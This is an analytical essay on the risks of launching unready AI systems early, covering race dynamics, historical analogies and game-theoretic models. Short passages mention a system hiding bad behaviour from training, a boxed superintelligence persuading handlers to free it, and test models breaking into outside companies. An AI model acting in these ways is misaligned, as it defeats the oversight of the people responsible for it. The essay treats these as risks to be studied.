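The thresholds so far apply to a catastrophe that ends everything. Most disasters, even very large ones, would leave survivors who could still launch a safer system later. If the catastrophe destroys a share d of the value of a good future, waiting has a value of 0.9 × (1 − cd), and launching a perfectly effective system now is better only when c × d exceeds 11 per cent. A catastrophe that destroyed half the value would have to be more than 22 per cent likely to justify launching now, and one that destroyed a tenth would not justify it even if it were certain.

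A pandemic certain to kill 100 million people would kill a little over 1 per cent of humanity. Launching now to prevent it would add ten percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, an expected loss of more than 800 million lives.

A survivable disaster could still make a later launch riskier, for example by scattering the safety team or leaving the next attempt to a less careful group. Suppose that only humanity's eventual survival matters and that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk. Waiting would reduce the risk to 10 per cent if no disaster occurred, but the survivors of a disaster would launch at 30 per cent. Launching a perfectly effective system now is then better if the disaster is more than 50 per cent likely. If the survivors would launch at 20 per cent or less, launching now is never better, because they would be taking no greater risk than the developer faces today.

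### Which dangerous technology should come first

Some writers argue that superintelligence should arrive before other technologies that could end civilisation, because it could protect people from them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that someone will probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity will have to take that gamble in any case. He argued that developing it first may remove the danger from advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines and weapons atom by atom. If nanotechnology came first, people would face its dangers and then those of superintelligence too. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence came "with great care, as soon as possible".

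Suppose the risk from nanotechnology is 10 per cent and the risk from superintelligence is 30 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, both risks apply and the total is 37 per cent, so superintelligence should come first even though it is three times as dangerous.

If the risk from superintelligence falls below about 22 per cent in the meantime, facing nanotechnology first gives the lower total risk. Bostrom himself saw "several quite strong reasons" in *Superintelligence* to expect the risk to fall significantly over several decades. He noted that researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling such a system, and that most of their best ideas were about a decade old or newer. He also argued that trying to steer a technology is not pointless even if someone will build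 it anyway, because it matters when the technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances.

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology. He added that nanotechnology could provide enormous computing power, which would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. But by AI he meant "Friendly AI", a system successfully designed to be benevolent, so his argument supports finishing that work sooner but doesn't support launching a system before the work is finished.

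Slowing the other technology could also put the order right. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Yudkowsky explained that people are drawn to the second half because a single group can speed up a technology, while slowing one down takes broad support and stopping it altogether tends to require everyone. But a single group can also launch a dangerous system without anyone else's agreement.

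Bostrom summarises a different argument for speed, from a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk for a while. The benefit depends on people spending the new wealth on protection, and on the growth not coming from the most dangerous technology.

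The ordering argument also depends on AI and the other dangers arriving separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, warns that rapid AI progress would bring new destructive technologies, including bioweapons. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom likewise expected the first superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing and advanced weapons quickly. Launching early might therefore make the other dangers arrive sooner, and people would be safer only if the system, or whoever controlled it, prevented those weapons from being used.

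### One narrow protective task

A developer might try to avoid the choice by using its unready system for only one protective task. For example, it could ask for a vaccine design and then shut the system down until testing was complete.

This would be a real improvement if the narrow use were much safer than a full launch. Suppose the narrow use carries a 5 per cent risk and averts the catastrophe half the time, and the full launch follows a year later at a 10 per cent risk. The narrow use is worthwhile if the catastrophe is more than about 9.5 per cent likely, compared with 20 per cent for a full launch now. If the narrow use carries a 1 per cent risk, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. If it is as dangerous as a full launch now, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, because the developer takes a 20 per cent risk and still faces the risk of the later launch.

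The main objection is that a task large enough to help may need a system that is already dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that AIs deliberately limited in ability make no lasting difference if they can neither defeat unlimited AIs nor prevent others from building them. He later called a task that would make such a difference a "pivotal act". A system able to stop every other laboratory in the world would have to outwit or overpower skilled people resisting it, and those abilities would make it dangerous if its goals were wrong. Bostrom thought that even a superintelligence restricted to written answers might persuade its handlers to release it.

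The objection is much stronger for some catastrophes than for others. A virus or an asteroid can't anticipate our plans, so a system could help against either without being good at outwitting people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins but cannot plan or act, which shows that a very useful ability can exist without the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky had imagined a fast general intelligence going from solving protein folding to molecular nanotechnology in about a week. AlphaFold doesn't refute that scenario, because it is not a general intelligence.

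People can also check some kinds of output before using it. Chemists can test a proposed drug, and doctors can try it on volunteers. But people can't check a plan this way if it works only when the system carries it out by itself, faster than they can follow. Checking takes time, so the narrow task helps only if people can finish the checks before the catastrophe.

### The Manhattan Project and the German bomb

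In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that research in Germany might lead to an atomic bomb. The United States then spent about 2 billion dollars on building one first, and the Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not. Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. A 1959 article reported that the highest risk he would accept was about three in a million, though Bethe insisted that there had never been any such chance. Compton's reasoning fits the case of a survivable catastrophe, because people could have recovered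 even if Germany had built the bomb and won, but not if the atmosphere had burned.

A few physicists made the check three years before the first test, using a small part of the project's time. But meeting a limit of three in a million requires great confidence in the calculation. In a report completed in August 1946, a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller still called for further work on the problem. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

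Germany was never close to building an atomic bomb. By the middle of 1942 it had given up on an all-out effort to build one, and in late 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little progress it had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, by which time the war with Japan had become the reason to hurry.

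### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In early 1976 a new strain of swine influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Clinics vaccinated more than 40 million people between 1 October and 16 December, when the government suspended the programme. The strain had never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases in all.

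The decision was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of another 1918 would have meant an expected 675 deaths, far more than the vaccine caused. If the only alternative to vaccinating everyone had been doing nothing, vaccination would have been a reasonable gamble.

The government had a safer option, however, which was to make the vaccine, store it and begin injections only if the virus reappeared. Russell Alexander, one of the government's advisers, raised this possibility in March, and Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, later favoured it. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that influenza could cross the country faster than clinics could distribute the stored doses. This was a serious objection in the spring, but it was weaker by October, after the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of the strain.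 Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision, when only production had to start early and vaccination could have waited for evidence.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The catastrophe was already happening when regulators considered the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020, so nobody had to forecast it. By official counts, the disease was killing more than 10,000 people a day. New vaccines had usually taken many years, but Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

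Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than usual mainly by doing several things at once. They overlapped stages of testing that normally run one after another, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. The American programme Operation Warp Speed paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If the trials had failed, the programme would have lost the money and thrown the doses away. Researchers studying related coronaviruses had already solved much of the design problem.

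The large trials still took place. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people, and of the 170 who fell ill in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Russia, by contrast, approved Sputnik V in August 2020, when its publicly reported trials had included only 76 people. Later results suggested that the vaccine worked well, but that evidence was not available when Russia approved it.

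The companies and regulators did give up some evidence about slower and rarer harms. The US Food and Drug Administration asked for a median of two months of observation after the last dose, much less than usual. In April 2021 American regulators recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after finding six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

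An AI developer can copy much of this schedule. It can recruit outside testers before training ends, test for different dangers at the same time, and build its monitoring systems before it knows whether it will launch. But some tests have to wait for the results of others, which determine what to look for next. Vaccine makers could also learn of a common side effect from a trial while it had harmed only a few volunteers, whereas an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might give no such warning before its first serious failure.

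## Competition as a reason to launch early

Developers often justify haste by saying that if they don't launch, somebody else will. They may mean that launching first would bring commercial gain, give them lasting strategic power, or keep a less careful developer from going first. People often treat these as one argument, but each depends on different premises, and a developer with good evidence for one may have none for the others.

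### Money, power and safety

The commercial argument is that a company could win customers and revenue by launching first that it would miss by launching second. It assumes that early customers will stay after rivals offer something as good, and that their business is worth the added launch risk. A board may gamble its shareholders' money to win a market, but a higher chance of catastrophe falls on everybody, including people who have no share in the gain. When the launch risk is serious, the commercial argument explains why a company would hurry but gives nobody else a reason to want it to.

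According to the power argument, the first company or country with transformative AI will gain an advantage that others cannot undo. For that to happen, the leader has to keep control of its own system and turn a lead of months into a decisive advantage before others catch up. People outside the winning side also need a reason to think the world will be better off with this winner than with its rival, or with several powers of similar strength.

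The safety argument for launching early is that if a careful developer doesn't launch first, a careless one will. It assumes that the rival is about to launch, that the rival's system would be more dangerous than the careful developer's system is today, that launching first would stop the rival or limit the damage, and that no safer step would do the same. The assumption that launching first would stop the rival is easy to overlook, but a launch does not remove a dangerous system from the rival's computers.

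### Karnofsky's deployment problem

The "deployment problem" is Karnofsky's name for the choice facing a developer on the verge of extremely powerful AI. The developer may cause a global catastrophe if it races ahead, but if it moves slowly, someone less cautious may cause one instead. Even a developer whose system is powerful and safe must decide what to do about others who are still building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which any mine could endanger all the runners.

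Karnofsky doubts that developers can tell which systems are dangerous, because training that penalises bad behaviour may teach a system to hide it until nobody can stop the system. He also expects that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to rule out a catastrophe, so commercial success is weak evidence that a system is ready to launch.

He hopes that cautious companies and governments will together always be strong enough to stop incautious ones from deploying dangerous systems, or to stop those systems from doing catastrophic harm. A cautious developer with a lead can do much to help without launching. It can spend the time on safety research, and it can look for evidence of danger and show it to others, who may then slow down too. It can offer a rival a deal or even a merger, since both may prefer to go slowly if the other does too. It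 can publish safety techniques while guarding its weights, which a thief could use less carefully. It can also help governments find and stop dangerous projects.

Karnofsky thinks a cautious developer should deploy a system urgently once it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for example to find and repair security holes before someone else's AI exploits them. His argument gives little support to launching a system before that point. He accepts that in theory a developer should launch whenever holding back is more dangerous than launching, but he warns that both dangers are hard to estimate and that a developer can easily persuade itself that its own system is the safer one.

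### Treating the rival's launch as the catastrophe

The calculation for an approaching catastrophe also works for a careless rival. Suppose again that a developer's launch risk is 20 per cent now and would be 10 per cent after another year of work, and that it will launch by then in any case. Let w be the chance that the rival launches within the year, q the launch risk of the rival's system, and s the chance that launching now would stop the rival. Launching now leads to a good outcome with probability

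0.8 × (1 − wq(1 − s))

and waiting leads to one with probability 0.9 × (1 − wq). The table shows how likely the rival's launch has to be before launching now is better.

| Launch risk of the rival's system | Launching now always stops the rival | It stops the rival half the time | It stops the rival a quarter of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Never better | Never better | Never better |
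| 20% | 56% | Never better | Never better |
| 40% | 28% | 50% | 83% |
| 60% | 19% | 33% | 56% |

If the rival's system is only as dangerous as the developer's current one, launching now is worthwhile only if doing so is very likely to stop the rival. The case for launching early is strong when the rival's system is much more dangerous and the developer has a definite way to stop the rival.

Putting a chatbot on sale a month before a competitor does not by itself give a company a way to stop the competitor's system from doing harm. The company might persuade a government to intervene, or use its own system to strengthen other people's defences. Disabling the competitor's system directly would be close to a pivotal act, with the dangers that Yudkowsky saw in one.

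### How long leads are and whether they last

Most published estimates of leads compare countries. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told an interviewer that the lead was only "three to six months", as Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported in August 2025. He has also estimated it at six to nine months.

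Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The same secrecy makes it hard to tell which American company is ahead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend enough to build a leading model, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace. If each keeps its strongest model private, neither can measure its lead from the other's public releases, so an executive who says the rival is three months behind is partly guessing.

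Followers can also catch up by copying. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk suggests that the total benefit of following is probably larger, because latecomers can also buy the same training materials more cheaply, use techniques others have already proved, or steal secrets.

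This weakens the case for an early public release. If Chinese companies gain about six months by learning from new American models, and American companies delay releasing those models by six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of material to learn from. The gap between the best models may then hardly change. The estimate is based on little evidence about distillation, and it applies poorly to a rival such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which has enough computing power and talent to make progress without copying.

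Companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a customer can still see what an AI coding agent does, because the agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine. Those actions are useful training data even without the reasoning behind them.

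The commercial evidence for launching early is mixed. ChatGPT launched before most of its competitors, in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours reports that it now has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US App Store in January 2025, but by August ChatGPT had six times as many daily users. ChatGPT's early start may have helped, though a better product would also explain these figures. Anthropic began selling its first chatbot after ChatGPT launched and still became OpenAI's main competitor. None of this suggests that a company loses its market by releasing one model a few months late.

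### Why a month of lead is worth more than it was

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a given length represents. The best outside evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

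The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less precise, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

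Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival when its progress doubles in speed. If the rival reaches the same level three months later and then speeds up too, the lead is still three months, but it represents twice as much progress as before. Pausing for those three months would give up as much progress as a six-month pause would have before the speedup. Each month has therefore become more valuable, which makes the power argument more tempting.

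Faster progress can also relieve the pressure. If the rival never speeds up, the three-month lead grows to 15 months within a year, which leaves plenty of time for testing. If the rival learns the method and speeds up on the same day, the lead shrinks to six weeks. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep secret how they sped up.

METR's figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a weaker source, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. Staff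 polls suggested that employees were about 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

Anthropic had not released the newest models in the assessment. Its staff were already using AI to build the next generation, which fits the "winner takes all" pattern that Stix and colleagues describe.

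### Who is the careless one?

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a DeepSeek model was the worst his company had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that the model had no blocks at all. This is specific evidence about one danger, but it comes from a competitor and concerns a model that newer ones have replaced.

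The American record gives little reason for confidence either. The models that broke into outside companies during tests in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. These incidents show that a developer can be concerned about safety and still lose control of its system. We can't tell from them which country is more careful, because Chinese companies may have had similar accidents without disclosing them.

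Suppose two laboratories each believe that their own launch risk is 20 per cent and the other's is 40 per cent, and each is sure that launching first would stop the other. Each should then launch as soon as it thinks the other is more than 28 per cent likely to launch within the year. At least one of them is wrong about the risks, and neither can find out which without seeing the other's test results. An outsider who hears both laboratories argue that launching first is safer should give that argument much less weight than either laboratory does.

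The argument also tends to compare the wrong systems. A developer may have earned its reputation for care through long testing, but if it launches early, it has to count the risk of the system it launches. In the worked example, that risk is 20 per cent, not the 10 per cent it would have reached with another year of work.

### When haste speeds up the rival

An early launch can change what the rival does. Suppose the rival's system has a launch risk of 40 per cent, the rival is 60 per cent likely to launch within the year, and launching now would stop the rival half the time. The chance of a good outcome is then 70.4 per cent from launching now and 68.4 per cent from waiting. But if an early launch alarmed the rival so much that it was certain to launch unless stopped, the chance from launching now would fall to 64 per cent, and waiting would be better.

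Amodei acknowledges part of this effect in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his statement. Secrecy protects against copying, but rivals can still react to a success they can see.

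A launch can make others hurry even when it reveals a much smaller advance than they think. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Nearly two years later, Chinese models were still about six months behind.

### The race to the top

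Amodei uses "Race to the Top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though his case for competing is often mistaken for that argument. When people choose Anthropic over other companies, Anthropic tells them to let those companies know which Anthropic practices attracted them. Amodei says that after a few such messages, the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

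This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, but the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported in the same month that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest public share offering ever, so the company also had strong commercial reasons to stay ahead. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

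The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that Anthropic encourages other companies both to adopt its safety practices and to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks the first effect doesn't justify the second, because he considers the best current practices badly inadequate. He and Amodei both accept that a company can influence the others from second place, though Amodei thinks it has more influence in the lead. A developer could therefore push its competitors toward better safety practices and still let one of them launch first.

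Amodei also rejects stopping AI development, because he believes AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does want the leading companies to slow down. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice if safe development is impossible. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

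### The contest between the United States and China

Opponents of a slowdown rely mainly on the power argument. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Sacks reasons that "every month counts" when the lead is so short. If AI brought military dominance, a country that fell behind might never catch up, while an accident caused by moving quickly is only a possibility. If the United States slowed down and China did not, it would also lose some of its lead for an uncertain gain in safety.

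Some supporters of safety work want to compete for a different reason. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. In February 2025 Amodei similarly proposed using export controls to produce a two-year lead. Like Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later, the plan depends on the leader pausing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that it would. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing is mostly psychological, so a larger lead may not remove it.

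*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues most directly against the power argument. It holds that a country that races may lose, may provoke a war, or may lose control of the system it builds. War is a danger partly because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A country that feared permanent defeat might also attack its rival's data centres before the rival finished. Rendall and colleagues admit that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power would be an extreme step.

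They reply to Aschenbrenner that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then persuade or force China to accept its safety rules. The US government would also have to care about those rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a dictator at home.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which calls the race to superintelligence self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper on the risks of attack, weaker safety restraints under competition, and domestic dictatorship. Some of these dangers grow the more strongly people believe the power argument. If the winner would gain complete and permanent control, the loser has more reason to strike first, and nobody could correct the winner's mistakes afterwards.

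If the advantage would be small or brief, both the dangers and the reason to race shrink. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence, and other writers expect spies to erase any technological lead quickly. It is therefore uncertain whether a lead of months could bring lasting power, and the argument for launching an unready system depends on confidence that it could.

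It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese officials do not obviously talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. This is weak evidence, because a government can conceal its aims. But if American leaders act as if China is certainly racing, they could persuade it to start.

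### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

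On average, experts who rated the risk from competition estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual (95 per cent interval 12.0 to 21.6). With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7 per cent. Catastrophic harm included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. Participants rated severity only for risks in their own fields, in late 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

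The large fall suggests that the experts thought people could do a good deal about racing, although Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting estimates also had more room to fall. They describe racing as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down loses ground to its competitors while the rest of society gets most of the benefit.

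## How races change the amount of safety work

The comparisons so far took each developer's launch risk as given, but competition can change how much safety work developers do before they launch. Researchers study this with game theory, working out what each competitor would choose given what the others choose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early and very simple model of such a race, and later researchers have extended it.

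### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. More caution therefore makes a team less likely to cause a disaster but more likely to lose.

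Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds someone else's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the follower expects (1 − e)s from staying behind and slightly less than s − Δ from overtaking. Overtaking is worthwhile when

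s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A higher level would let the follower overtake, and a lower one would add danger without any gain, because the leader is already winning.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The follower could win by choosing a safety level below 0.2, but its expected payoff would be less than the 0.2 (half of 0.4) it expects from letting the leader win. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

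Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would then get 1 and the follower 0.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the follower could cut its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8. The leader would respond by cutting its own level slightly, and the follower would cut again. This would continue until the leader's safety level was 0.4 and the follower's was 0.2. That is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could gain by changing its choice alone.

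These figures depend on how bad the teams think a disaster would be. Suppose a team values winning at 100, a rival's safe victory at 50 and a disaster at 0. The gap between winning and coming second is half the gap between winning and disaster, so the team's enmity is 0.5. If the team comes to value disaster at −400, the first gap is only a tenth of the second, and its enmity falls to 0.1. A lead of 0.2 is then more than enough for full safety. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

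*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that competitors will deploy early however large the catastrophe is. A catastrophe that harms everyone equally does a competitor the same harm whether it moves first or lets its rival move, so it doesn't affect the choice. That reasoning holds if the danger is the same whoever launches. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can lower the danger by letting a more careful team win, so the size of the catastrophe still matters.

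### More teams, more enmity and the value of skill

To work out the average risk across many races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Differences in capability usually decide the race when μ is large, so skimping on safety gains a team little, but when μ is small a team can win by taking risks. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, depending on what the teams know.

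| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less enmity and a greater weight on skill make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly. Only weak teams gamble under those conditions, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

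Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous. In their model, firms split scarce resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts more of the same total into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, though a merger would also concentrate power, which some opponents of racing fear.

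### Why knowing more about rivals can raise the danger

A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, must choose a safety level s that suits an average race. If it lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the one race in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

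Once a team learns its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. Weaker teams choose less safety because they would otherwise probably lose. Once every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and each has a capability of 3. If each team knows only its own capability, both choose full safety. If they learn that they are equally capable, both abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. But if the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, knowing both increases safety. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 if it knows only its own capability, and full safety if it knows how far ahead it is.

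The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* show that total ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. This is a narrower claim than the one in its abstract, which presents knowledge as dangerous in general. When teams already know their own capabilities, learning each other's can raise or lower the risk, depending on the race. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Total ignorance is also hard to imagine late in a real race, when developers can at least test their own systems.

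*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so the team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A team that leads by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. With a lead of 0.2, the probability is 55 per cent when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 10. When m is very large, the model becomes the earlier one, and the leader again chooses Δ/e.

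When luck affects who wins, developers have less reason to cut corners, because a small lead no longer guarantees victory. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, weaker competitors mainly learn from public knowledge that a gamble would be futile. Competitors choose their precautions based on how decisive they believe the race to be, so exaggerated claims about rapid and certain progress could make developers less careful.

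Cold War cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases show that beliefs about rivals can change how fast governments move, but they don't test the model. In the missile case, the United States built weapons quickly, which isn't the same as skipping safety checks.

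Secrecy may reduce racing between two firms that would otherwise discover they are level, but it also makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep, an effect that a single-round model leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Both risk a disaster when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Under some conditions, permanent racing is the only stable outcome, and racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model with the same structure and reports that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A firm that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival has kept its promise to slow down.

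### When safety research backfires

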